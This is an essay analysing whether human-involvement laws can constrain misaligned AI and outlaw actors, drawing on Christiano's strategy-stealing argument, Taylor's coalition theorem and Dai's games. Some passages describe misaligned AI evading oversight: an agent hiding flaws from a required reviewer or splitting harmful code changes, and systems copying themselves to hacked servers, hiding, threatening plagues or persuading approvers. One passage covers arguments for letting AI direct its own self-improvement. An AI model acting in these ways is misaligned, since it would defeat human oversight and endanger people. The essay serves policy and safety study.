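# Whether human-involvement mandates can bind misaligned AI and outlaw actors

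## Human-involvement mandates and the actors who do not obey them

A human-involvement mandate is a legal requirement that a person perform, approve or supervise a given kind of work or decision. Examples include laws that allow only doctors to refuse insurance claims and laws that require schoolteachers to be human. Legislators in Europe and the United States have written many such rules in the last few years, as artificial intelligence (AI) has taken on more of people's work, often faster and at lower cost.

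Like any law, a mandate constrains the people who obey it. Criminals and hostile states may ignore it, and so may misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims that the person or organisation they act for did not intend. Such a system has no obvious reason to respect a statute. If those who obey the law must work at the pace of a human reviewer and those who break it need not, a rule meant to keep people in charge might make them easier to defeat. People disagree about how serious this problem is and what could be done about it.

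### The competitive penalty

Suppose two lenders offer the same loans. At the first, a loan officer reads every application, which takes two days and costs $40. At the second, an AI system decides in a minute for a few cents. Most borrowers prefer the faster answer and lower fee, so the first lender loses customers. Its managers may believe that loan officers make fairer decisions, and they may be right, but they will have to drop the review or keep losing business. The competitive penalty is the speed, money or influence they lose by keeping people involved when rivals do not.

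Now the legislature requires both lenders to use a loan officer. Both take two days and pay $40, so neither loses customers to the other because of the review. The expense and the wait remain, and the rule has removed only the disadvantage of competing with a lender that skips the review. Neither lender could have afforded to keep up human review alone, which is a good reason to make it a legal duty instead of leaving it to conscience.

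Then a third lender appears and ignores the rule. It operates from abroad under a false name and approves loans in a minute. Before the mandate, the second lender could have matched its speed, but now the third has an advantage over both. With loans, the damage is probably limited, and the police may well find the culprit. The problem is much worse if the contest is over network security or political influence and the third competitor is an AI system that nobody controls.

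The example assumes that human review is a net cost to whoever carries it out, which is not always true. *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a Californian employment bill, describes automated systems as making decisions with an efficiency and scale far beyond human abilities, but as hazardous without proper oversight when those decisions affect someone's life. A lender whose AI system approves bad loans loses money on them. If the loan officer catches enough of those loans, the review pays for itself and the lender can be expected to keep it without a law. Mandates matter in the remaining cases, where the review benefits the public but not the firm that pays for it.

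### Why people want mandates

Trade unions want mandates partly to protect jobs. Other supporters want someone to catch the machine's errors and someone the public can trust. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument, which applies to whole societies. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers. In the US, wages and other payments for labour have taken about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

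People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that the influence people have simply by being necessary may matter more, and that it is easy to miss because no one has seen a society without it. The closest they have to a test case is the rentier state, a country that lives mainly on oil or similar income. Its government can act more independently of its citizens because it depends less on their taxes.

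If AI systems come to do most of the work, this dependence weakens everywhere. Companies that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that hand control to AI, and countries that rely on people for defence or economic planning would fall behind those that don't. This can happen without any AI system plotting it, because each firm and ministry does what makes sense for itself, and people gradually lose the means to reverse the result. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and plausibly in extinction.

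The argument rests on a mechanism and some historical parallels, which may overstate how much dependence explains. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who supply little labour and no soldiers, but pensioners vote and have working relatives who would object if the state abandoned them. It is hard to know how long such protections would last if nobody's labour mattered.

The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose include laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular fields, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets. They would also tax AI-generated revenue progressively and use some of the money to subsidise human participation. In terms of their argument, a mandate legally requires human involvement where it is no longer needed in practice.

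Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones on the way to more durable measures. The more value a restriction sacrifices, the more companies stand to gain by evading it, and some may delegate authority to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". If only some countries adopt restrictions, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say. Oversight may also fail because AI labour is too fast and complex for anyone to follow. Mandates also rely on the state, which faces the same pressures as the firms it regulates, and those firms will lobby it.

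These warnings mostly concern firms and governments that respond to ordinary incentives. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish their scenario from two more familiar dangers, deliberate misuse of AI and misaligned systems that escape human control. But mandates look risky because of those two dangers. A reader could accept everything in the paper and still think a broad mandate would do more harm than good, if it gave outlaws and misaligned systems a large enough advantage.

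### What the rules require, and whether they apply yet

The mandates legislators have passed are much narrower than this. Most protect patients, pupils, employees or people subject to an official decision. They differ in how much they require of the person involved, and so in how large a competitive penalty they could create.

The most demanding rules require a person to do the work. California passed two in 2026. One requires staff and contractors in public schools to be natural persons (EdSource, *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students*). The bill originally included sweeping restrictions on classroom technology, but legislators narrowed it because they worried about how schools would implement it. The other requires the instructor of record for a California State University course to be a person, though staff may still use AI tools to assist them, according to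 the legislative analysis (California Legislature, *SB 928*, 2026). So even a rule of this kind may determine who holds the post but not how much of the work AI does. Some proposals go further and list specific tasks. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026), a survey of American legislation, describes an Illinois bill that would forbid AI to conduct nursing assessments, write care plans or decide whom to admit and discharge.

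Approval rules let a machine do the work but hold the result until a person approves it. For instance, Washington State has passed a law requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Where the employer relies mainly on the system, a human reviewer must corroborate its recommendation by compiling independent evidence about the worker, as Khan explains; clicking a button would not be enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 because he considered its rules overly broad, Bloomberg Government reported in *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He signed the new version on 30 September 2026, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026),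 which co-sponsored it. Employers' duties do not begin until 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

Under a supervision rule, a person watches the system and can step in, but the system does not wait for permission. The main example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The article also includes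 an approval rule, under which nobody may act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Article 14 is law but does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety legislation. The official reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. Most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt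 unless their design changes significantly. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the reform was discussed in terms of "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She considers the Act overregulated and thinks the delay only gives Brussels more time. The delay suggests that legislators feel a competitive penalty too, or at least expect voters and companies to feel one.

Military rules tend to be looser. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, required that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording does not require a person to approve each strike. The directive is also an instruction to the department's own staff and places no duty on an adversary.

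Some American rules require very little human involvement. Virginia's 2025 law on criminal justice decisions requires only some kind of "human involvement", and some bills would exempt a firm from disclosing its use of AI if any human has reviewed the document. Khan warns that a cursory look can then become an escape clause, and cites researchers who call the human in the loop "procedural theater". Requiring human review does not ensure that it catches anything. The unions also consider their work unfinished. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that they won seven of the nine AI bills they had pressed Newsom to sign, but lost two that would have protected healthcare workers.

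All of these rules impose duties on people and organisations. The AI Act, for example, applies to providers who put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But the penalties work only against someone with something to lose. Where the EU's AI Office supervises a system directly, it can impose daily payments of up to 5% of the operator's average daily income or turnover. An AI system running on stolen computers has little or no turnover, and it does not seek access to the EU market.

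### Three kinds of non-complier

Actors who escape a mandate are better not treated as a single group, because the available remedies depend a good deal on who is escaping it and how.

A human-involvement mandate can constrain a misaligned AI system through the law-abiding organisation that runs it. For example, the law might require an engineer to approve each code change made by a software company's AI agent. The agent may have an aim the company did not intend and no regard for the law, but if the company complies, the agent's code does not go live until the engineer agrees. The agent can try to get round this by hiding a flaw where the engineer is unlikely to look, or by splitting a harmful change into pieces that each look harmless. The company has its own reasons, beyond complying with the law, to want to catch the agent doing this.

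That help disappears once a misaligned AI system operates outside anyone's control, for instance after copying itself to servers it has hacked or rented with stolen money. It has no employer to fine and no licence to revoke, legal penalties may not deter it, and no engineer reviews its decisions before it acts on them. People can still try to shut it down or cut it off from the services it uses. It may also have to deal with banks, suppliers and other organisations that obey the law, so a mandate could constrain it somewhat through them.

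An outlaw actor is a person, group or state that knowingly breaks the rules when using AI. The AI system may be doing exactly what its principal wants, as when a gang uses it to run frauds. Research that makes AI systems more faithful to their principals does not protect against this, and could make the gang more effective. However, there is a human to arrest or deter. If the outlaw is a state, other governments cannot arrest it and have to rely on sanctions, negotiation or force. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, make enforcement harder because no supplier can withdraw the service.

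A single case can move from one of these situations to another. An agent inside a company might copy itself to systems outside it, and a gang might lose control of a system after removing its safeguards. Some competitors fit none of these situations. A firm in a country without a mandate breaks no law by automating everything, yet it puts firms elsewhere at the same competitive disadvantage. Fixing that requires an agreement between countries, which is why Kulveit and colleagues emphasize international coordination so heavily. A firm that satisfies a vague review requirement by glancing at the screen may also be within the law as written, and if so, the legislature needs to write a more precise requirement.

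### Two questions to keep apart

Whether a mandate binds an actor is a separate question from whether it leaves everyone else weaker against that actor. People often confuse the two and conclude that a mandate must help outlaws because outlaws will ignore it. An AI system on stolen servers will certainly ignore California's rule that schoolteachers be human, but it is difficult to see how human teachers make anyone much easier to attack.

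A rule that an engineer must approve every change to a company's software may constrain a misaligned agent inside the company quite well. But it may also delay an urgent security repair while an outside attacker, who needs no approval, is already exploiting the flaw.

The answer to the second question depends on what work the mandate covers, how much slower people are at it, and whether speed or scale decides the contest. It also depends on whether the law lets people copy an opponent's methods, as the strategy-stealing argument for matching unaligned AI requires. A mandate can also affect how many dangerous opponents there are. If human supervisors stop some misaligned systems before they escape the organisations that run them, defenders will be slower but will face fewer such systems, and the balance between those two effects could differ between kinds of work.

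## The strategy-stealing argument for matching unaligned AI

One response to outlaws is to let everyone else use the same methods. AI systems that work for people could then trade, negotiate and write software without waiting for a person, as a misaligned system can. This response depends on reasoning that Paul Christiano sets out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The post is about AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue the aims their principals intend, and does not mention mandates. Christiano calls misaligned systems "unaligned".

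### Keeping 99% of the future

Christiano supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He would like to conclude that humans can expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to eventually go to things they like. Controlling most of the resources does not guarantee this, because a small competitor with a better method can overtake a large one. But suppose the humans divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI and as good at gaining influence. Each of the 100 equal competitors can then expect 1% of the total, so the humans together can expect 99%.

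The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money or computing power. People need this flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the very long run, whereas an AI that wants only paperclips can start building paperclip factories at once.

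Making money is the easiest strategy to copy. If an unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned one can trade in the same way and pay the profits into its principal's account. Christiano thinks most ways of gathering resources can be copied like this. Favouring allies can be copied too, provided you have as many potential allies as your rival does, so a majority can copy a minority but not always the reverse. Some strategies may be impossible to copy. Christiano imagines a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values. People with other values cannot make the same moves within it, and their best hope is to keep the option of setting up a different parliament.

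Christiano says that he has no clean argument for the strategy-stealing assumption, although people sometimes cite it as if it were a theorem. He treats it as a plausible default, lists eleven ways it could fail, and concludes that it "isn't really true" but is close enough to true to be worth acting on while people study the failures.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in a comment on Christiano's post how the world would arrive at a 99-to-1 split. Shah usually worries about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy powerful AI anyway, and in those he would expect unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources. He thought the 99-to-1 case could arise if people had mostly solved alignment but still built a few unaligned systems by accident, or if malicious people built some on purpose. Concerns about outlaws and mandates also make the most sense in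 this case, because most powerful AI systems work for people who obey the law and a few do not.

### An equally good strategy, which need not be a copy

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where it describes an argument that one player has a strategy at least as good as the other's because they could use the same one. In noughts and crosses, for example, an extra mark never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that method as if going second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method. The argument requires only that the first player could use the method, so it is a misreading to take the name to mean that humans should watch what an unaligned AI does and imitate it.

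Christiano's assumption is also a claim about what strategies exist. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime participant in online AI safety debates, asked in a comment on Christiano's post what would happen if the unaligned AI had a long-term plan that the aligned AI could not observe or understand. Christiano replied that he imagined the aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival had used to find the plan, but on behalf of its own principal, rather than observing the plan and copying it.

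The resulting plan could look quite different from the AI's. Suppose an unaligned AI's best move is a surprise attack that kills nearly everyone. The human counterpart might be to find the AI's servers and disable them first. One critic of the post pointed out that the AI will hide from the much larger group opposed to it to prevent this, and people cannot strike first at an opponent they don't know about. If so, the humans have no equally good strategy and the assumption fails in that case, no matter how freely the law lets them act.

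The assumption also does not imply that matching the AI is the best humans can do. Christiano ends by remarking that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. So a law that forbids people to use one of the AI's methods puts them at a disadvantage only if no lawful method works about as well. A rule that a person must approve every share purchase would end trading in milliseconds, but it would barely affect a pension fund that holds shares for decades, and the fund can gain a good deal of flexible influence that way.

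### Taylor's theorem

The step from equal ability to equal shares comes from Jessica Taylor, whose *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* makes it precise. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action from the same list, and the rules then divide one unit of some good among the players, with no negative shares. The division may also depend on a fact that nobody knows in advance, such as which technology will matter most. The game is symmetric if the shares don't depend on who the players are, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players acting together. Its policy specifies what each member will do, possibly with some randomness.

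Let *k* be a whole number greater than 1. Taylor's Theorem 2 concerns a coalition that contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game and knows the policy of the minority outside it. Such a coalition can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The proof is short:

1. The majority divides itself into *k* − 1 groups, each with as many members as the minority. It has enough people, because the minority is at most 1/*k* of all the players. Anyone left over may do anything.
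2. Each group plays the minority's policy. If the policy involves chance, each group rolls its own dice.
3. There are now *k* teams of the same size playing the same policy, namely the minority and the *k* − 1 groups. Since the game is symmetric, they all have the same expected share. Call it *v*.
4. No share is negative and all the shares add up to 1, so *k* times *v* is at most 1, and *v* is at most 1/*k*.
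5. The majority gets everything that the minority does not, which is 1 − *v*, or at least (*k* − 1)/*k*.

Christiano's example treats each 1% of the world's resources as a player. The AI is one player, the humans are 99, and *k* is 100. If each human player draws an action from the AI's policy, all 100 players expect 1/100, and the humans together expect 99/100.

The humans don't have to work out which technology will matter, because the 99 players who use the AI's policy make the same guess it does. They don't need much coordination either. Taylor notes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, but the majority's plan doesn't rely on a secret known to all its members, because each group within the majority has to coordinate internally only as well as the minority does.

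Knowing the minority's policy is harder in the real world than in the game. What works for an actor depends on where it is and what it has. A bank could not copy the literal actions of an AI system running on stolen servers. Taylor suggests thinking of an action as a way of turning one's own situation into a plan for gathering resources, but she concedes that it is not obvious how to interpret a rival's behaviour this way.

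A minority has no comparable guarantee. Taylor shows this with a game in which every player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number split the prize equally. If the members of a majority coalition all name the same randomly chosen number, each outsider has a one in a thousand chance of matching it, and the outsiders together can expect at most a thousandth of the prize. So the theorem guarantees humans nothing if unaligned AI already controls more than half of the relevant resources.

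### How much a majority can be sure of

The guarantee rises in steps because *k* must be a whole number. A coalition with 60% of the players is below two thirds, so the theorem guarantees it only one half. A commenter on Taylor's post showed that some games do limit a coalition of that size to one half, so a better proof could not raise the guarantee.

Five people each choose red or blue. Those who chose the less common colour win, and each loser pays $1 into a pot that the winners divide equally. Two players form a partnership in which one always picks red and the other always picks blue. The other three form the majority coalition. If all three pick blue, there are four blues and one red, so the red player collects $4, and the partnership gains $3 while the coalition loses $3. The coalition does better by splitting, say with two blues and one red. Then three blues pay $1 each and two reds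 collect $1.50 each, so the partnership gains 50 cents and the coalition loses 50 cents. Swapping the colours gives the same results, so the coalition always loses.

Adding $1 to each person's result and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game. The coalition's best outcome is then one half, although it has three fifths of the players. With more players and more colours, the same thing happens to larger majorities. In a game with 100 colours, a coalition of 199 out of 299 players, or 66.6%, still cannot get more than half.

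In each case, the smaller side benefits when the majority divides into groups of the minority's size and has members left over. This matters a lot if people and unaligned AI are closely matched, but very little in Christiano's example. A coalition just short of 99% can still be sure of 98/99, or 98.99%.

### What a mandate removes from the proof

Every player in Taylor's game has the same list of actions, but a human-involvement mandate shortens the list for those who obey it. In the second step of the proof, each human group adopts the minority's policy. If that policy ever requires an action the mandate forbids, a group that obeys the mandate cannot follow it. The human groups and the AI then play different policies, and there is no reason to expect equal shares.

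How much humans lose by keeping a person involved depends on how much the mandate reduces their productivity. Suppose each of 100 players either lets AI act alone or keeps a person in the process, and they divide a prize in proportion to what they produce. With no mandate, all of them let AI act alone and each gets 1%. Then a law requires a person in the process, and 99 players comply while the hundredth, an unaligned AI, ignores it. If acting alone is twice as productive, the AI gets 2 units out of 101, or about 2%. If it is ten times as productive, the AI gets 10 out of 109, or 9.2%. At a hundred times, it gets 100 out of 199, just over half. A mandate that only halves productivity reduces the law-abiding players' combined share by about one percentage point, at least in a contest with a single round. They would lose more if the advantage let the AI grow faster year after year.

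Many mandates, such as the rule that schoolteachers be human, would cause almost no loss because they remove nothing the proof depends on. The proof also holds if the law leaves an equally good substitute. Even where the proof fails, the humans may still secure their share in another way, since the theorem describes only one.

The mandate also restricts the strategies available to a misaligned AI inside a law-abiding company, so the lopsided game above describes only systems outside anyone's control and AI that serves outlaws. Christiano's argument is about unaligned AI, but the proof depends only on what the minority can do, regardless of what it wants.

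### Christiano's list of failures

A mandate is only one reason humans might be unable to match an unaligned AI. Several of the eleven failures on Christiano's list are relevant to whether repealing mandates would help.

Christiano considers misalignment the most important way the argument could fail. If every sufficiently smart AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and useless for everybody else. This complicates the case against mandates, because people benefit from handing a decision to AI only if it will do roughly what they want. They therefore lose little from a law that prevents the handover when alignment is poor, and more when it is good. In the comments, Christiano added a failure he had left out of the post. He was particularly worried that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed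 a good idea at the time, which would increase the unaligned share. A mandate could make that mistake harder to make, which would protect the 99 in the 99-to-1 example.

People also care how they get their resources, and a competitor who doesn't might pull ahead. Christiano thinks strong preferences of this kind probably break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority can agree to "crush anyone unscrupulous". A human-involvement mandate is a preference of this kind written into law. For example, voters who want a doctor to make the final decision about their treatment are willing to accept a slower health service. Christiano expects people's short-term preferences to be mostly compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but says he is not confident of this.

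The argument can also fail because humans want to enjoy some of their resources now. Suppose an AI with 1% of all resources spends everything on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. Christiano says it would not be surprising if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. The exact figure is 9.2%, since the AI spends 1 unit and the humans spend 9.9. He describes this as a one-time advantage, some of which a majority might recover by taxing savers. Wei Dai thought this was too relaxed, because if people would decide on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long run, they could lose much of what the universe has to offer even from a one-time loss.

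By comparison, suppose that a mandate's human reviewers absorb a tenth of everything people have, and people devote all the rest to the future. They spend 89.1 units against the AI's 1, and the AI gets 1.1%. By this measure, the reviewers are a minor handicap, much smaller than ordinary consumption. Mandates are dangerous mainly because of the delay and the things people cannot do at all while they wait for approval.

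Human fragility is a different handicap. People have to stay alive, partly because they want to and partly because an AI that serves them needs their instructions. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can gain leverage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people live on. Christiano points out that machines depend on complicated infrastructure of their own, so humans might have the advantage instead. But a mandate could make human fragility a bigger handicap. If every software repair needs an engineer's approval, an epidemic that keeps the engineers at home also stops the repairs.

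Persuasion poses a similar problem. An enemy that can change the mind of the person an AI serves does not have to kill them, and a legally required approver is an obvious target. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but most would hate to live like that. An approver cannot do it, because the job consists of reading what other people and machines send in.

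Other failures have little to do with mandates. Suppose that 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority cannot make the same threat, because it wants the world to survive. Christiano was unsure how serious this problem was, but he could imagine it being a big deal.

Recklessness falls in between. An agent that does not mind if the world is destroyed can use productive but dangerous technologies that more careful agents avoid. Human review is one form of care, so mandating it may well increase the reckless agent's advantage. But people who value their lives would want to test a dangerous technology before using it even without a mandate, and that alone would make them slower than a reckless agent. Christiano thought the problem was fairly small because killing everyone on purpose looked much easier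 to him than doing it by accident. Although fewer people are trying to, he did not think they were few enough to make accidents the larger risk. He added that this was a fact about current technology and that he could easily be wrong.

### Can people use a strategy they do not understand?

The longest argument under Christiano's post was about a problem with human approval in general. Christiano wanted an aligned AI to respect its user's wishes and accept correction, but also to compete with unaligned systems that plan far ahead with superhuman skill. Wei Dai saw a tension between these goals. Users make mistakes, including failing to understand complicated or subtle strategies. An AI that does only what its user can understand therefore cannot use a superhuman strategy, whereas an unaligned AI does not have to wait for a user.

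Christiano answered that he had never meant to limit the AI in that way. His earlier writings described AI systems that copy what a person would do or approve of, but those were a step in training. The system people finally used would learn from an even smarter AI, and its judgement of which resources were worth having would reflect everything the unaligned systems knew. The user would not have to say "start a car company". It would be better to ask the AI to gain influence that the user would control and could later use for any purpose.

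Much of the confusion was about what it means for a person to approve a plan. Dai distinguished plans that a person can understand from those they can only evaluate. People understand a plan when they grasp the reasons for it themselves, perhaps after an AI assistant has explained them. They can evaluate a plan without seeing how the whole plan fits together, by taking part in a procedure that scores it, such as having several AI assistants check different parts. Dai concluded that Christiano must have evaluation in mind, because requiring understanding would rule out superhuman strategies from the start.

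Dai was still not satisfied, and gave the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player may know that the AI is taking up better positions but not know which moves would produce equally good ones. The player's only remedy is to hand every decision to another AI that plays directly to win. Christiano, who had written that he would have little time for the discussion, held that if a user expects the resources other agents are gathering to be more useful than those the user's own AI is gathering, the user's AI would do better, by the user's standards, to gather those resources instead.

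Suppose a human-involvement mandate requires a person to approve each move a chess program makes. If the reviewer approves everything, the program plays at full strength, but the approval is a formality. Rejecting every move that looks odd makes the program play worse, because many of its best moves look odd to humans. The reviewer could do better than either by checking for specific kinds of harm, such as a move that breaks the rules, and otherwise trusting the program.

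This suggests that the wording of a mandate could matter more than how many decisions it covers. California's SB 947 requires a reviewer to gather independent evidence before a worker is dismissed, which means the reviewer needs something close to an understanding of the decision. That is reasonable for dismissals, since employers don't need superhuman strategies to make them. In network defence or military planning, the same requirement would face Dai's objection. A rule that let the reviewer rely on tested AI tools, or approve a plan's aims and limits without following every step, would preserve more of Christiano's argument. It would also depend heavily on the tools being trustworthy and on reviewers actually using them.

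### When the total is not fixed

In April 2026 Wei Dai returned to the subject with a small game meant to show that strategy-stealing can fail even for players who care only about outcomes. At most one of the two players, A and B, can win. They value the possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

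A wants to win but would be fairly content if B won. B cares only about winning and sees A's victory as no better than a disaster that ruins them both.

A moves first and can press a dangerous button, surrender, or pass. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Surrendering gives B the win. If A passes, B gets the same three options, but pressing the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

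We can solve the game by starting at the end. If B gets the button, pressing it is worth 60% of 3, or 1.8, to B. Passing is worth 50% of 3, or 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee that passing will lead B to press, which gives A a 60% chance of an outcome worth 2, or 1.2. Pressing first gives A a 60% chance of an outcome worth 3, or 1.8. Surrendering is worth 2 for certain, so A surrenders and B wins without either of them pressing the button.

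A had the same options as B, the advantage of moving first, and no law against pressing the button. A lost because it cared about something besides winning. If A had been as indifferent to B's success as B was to A's, surrendering and passing would both have been worth nothing to A, so it would have pressed the button and probably won. Having the same freedom of action as an opponent does not help a player who is unwilling to use it. The game is an example of the threat on Christiano's list that is simple enough to calculate.

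Dai concluded that strategy-stealing needs a unit-sum game and that the real world is not one. The totals in the table differ from row to row, so the players are not dividing a fixed prize. The total also varies in technological races, because an accident can leave everyone worse off.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Dai had named as someone who took strategy-stealing seriously, replied that the contest is mostly unit-sum if people have almost completely solved alignment and care mainly about resources in the very long run. The supply of stars does not depend on who ends up with them, so one side's gain is roughly the other's loss. He agreed that strategy-stealing does not work while alignment is unsolved. Even once it is solved, he thought, people might have to do very unpleasant things to keep up, such as living in bunkers to avoid engineered diseases.

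Dai doubted that even space would be a fixed prize, because rivals might use up much of it in the race to claim it. In another of Dai's examples, two players each own half a galaxy and spend from it to compete for a second galaxy, which is divided in proportion to their spending. Each does best by spending half of what it owns. They end up with 0.75 of a galaxy each, but would have had a whole one each if they had agreed to split the new galaxy evenly. Greenblatt thought that very fast probes would take only a tiny fraction of anyone's resources, so spending more would gain very little, although he said he had not looked into this seriously.

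Even if Greenblatt is right about the very long run, most of the contests that mandates affect now are not close to unit-sum. A cyberattack on a hospital destroys far more than the attacker gains. The defenders in such a contest may be in A's position, with more to lose from escalation than their opponent has. Relaxing a mandate would reduce only the part of their disadvantage that comes from being slow.

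In a separate discussion, Greenblatt named two further ways strategy-stealing could fail. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that might allow someone with very few resources to destroy everything unless everywhere was policed. The other is a race to launch space probes, which could put people who want more time to reflect at a disadvantage. A law requiring people to deliberate before launching would put them at the same disadvantage. How much they would lose by starting late depends on whether latecomers can be shut out for good and whether those who already hold territory can keep it. Greenblatt guessed there was about an 80% chance that conflict in space would favour the defender in most respects.

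## The objection that mandates weaken only those who obey

In the contest above with a hundred players, a mandate that halved productivity reduced the law-abiding players' combined share of the prize by only about one percentage point. But that contest had one round, and each player's share was proportional to its output. A critic of mandates can fairly object that real contests differ. An outlaw might reinvest its gains until it overtakes everyone else. It might also stay small and do enormous damage in one attack, in which case its share of the world's resources hardly matters.

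### How quickly an outlaw could catch up

Suppose an outlaw has 1% of the world's resources and law-abiding people have the other 99%. Both reinvest what they earn, but the outlaw's resources grow faster because nobody has to approve what its AI systems do. After *t* years, the ratio of the outlaw's resources to everyone else's is e^(*dt*)/99, where *d* is the difference between the two growth rates. The outlaw catches up when e^(*dt*) reaches 99, which takes about 4.6/*d* years because the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6.

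| Difference in growth rates, per year | Years to parity, starting from 1% | The same, after lawful resources halve once | Years to parity, starting from one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 92 | 78 | 276 |
| 50 percentage points | 9.2 | 7.8 | 28 |
| 200 percentage points | 2.3 | 2.0 | 6.9 |

These figures assume continuous compounding and a gap that never closes, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. Only the difference between the growth rates matters, whether the lawful economy grows by 2% a year or 200%.

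A one-off loss is much less serious than a lasting difference in growth. If a mandate halved lawful resources once and did nothing else, the outlaw's share would rise from 1% to about 2% and stay there. If the outlaw also grows faster, the halving brings parity forward by 14 years when the gap in annual growth rates is 5 percentage points, but by only about four months when it is 200. An outlaw that starts with a millionth of the world's resources needs only three times as long to reach parity as one that starts with a hundredth. Keeping outlaws small therefore delays parity, but not by much if the growth gap is very large.

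Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, describes an extreme case in his essay of 10 August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which an AI system improves its own efficiency and gets 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. With 1% of them, for example, it would have 100 units of intelligence against 99. Zuckerberg concludes that any laboratory which does not let its AI direct a substantial amount of computing power towards self-improvement will fall behind. A law requiring people to direct AI research would put every law-abiding laboratory in that position, though Zuckerberg is not discussing mandates.

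He hopes that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at about the same time and check one another. They would build enough computing capacity to keep up in the race while devoting most of it to goals that people choose. However, he accepts that an AI engaged in self-improvement is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". His answer to the growth problem therefore involves deliberately running some AI that people don't direct and trusting that the rest will outweigh it. The technology newsletter Platformer objected that his essay treats AI safety as a question of who holds power, when people may be unable to control the systems at all. If they can't, more laboratories of this kind would mean more possible opponents.

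### Which mandates would slow growth

A mandate slows growth if it reduces what people can invest or delays work that makes later work more productive. Suppose everyone reinvests all their output and human review absorbs a tenth of it. Growth then falls by a tenth. An economy that would otherwise grow at 20% a year grows at 18%, and an outlaw that skips the review and starts at 1% of that economy's size needs 230 years to catch up. But if AI has raised growth to 500% a year, the same review lowers growth by 50 percentage points, and the outlaw catches up in nine years. So a mandate that is harmless in today's economy could become dangerous in a much faster-growing one, even if it absorbs the same share of output.

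Most existing mandates, such as California's rule on dismissals, apply to work that has little to do with such a race, so obeying them creates almost no disadvantage in it. The growth objection is much stronger against mandates on AI research, chip design or automated investment, where each improvement helps produce the next.

The outlaw's growth also has limits. An outlaw with one per cent of the world economy would be about the size of the Dutch economy and difficult to hide. To keep growing, it would need chips, electricity and labour that it could only get by trading with law-abiding people or stealing from them. Its growth would attract more attention and give governments more reason to stop it. They might still have too little time if the growth gap were 200 points, but a gap of 5 points would give them decades, and it is hard to imagine that they would not act in that time.

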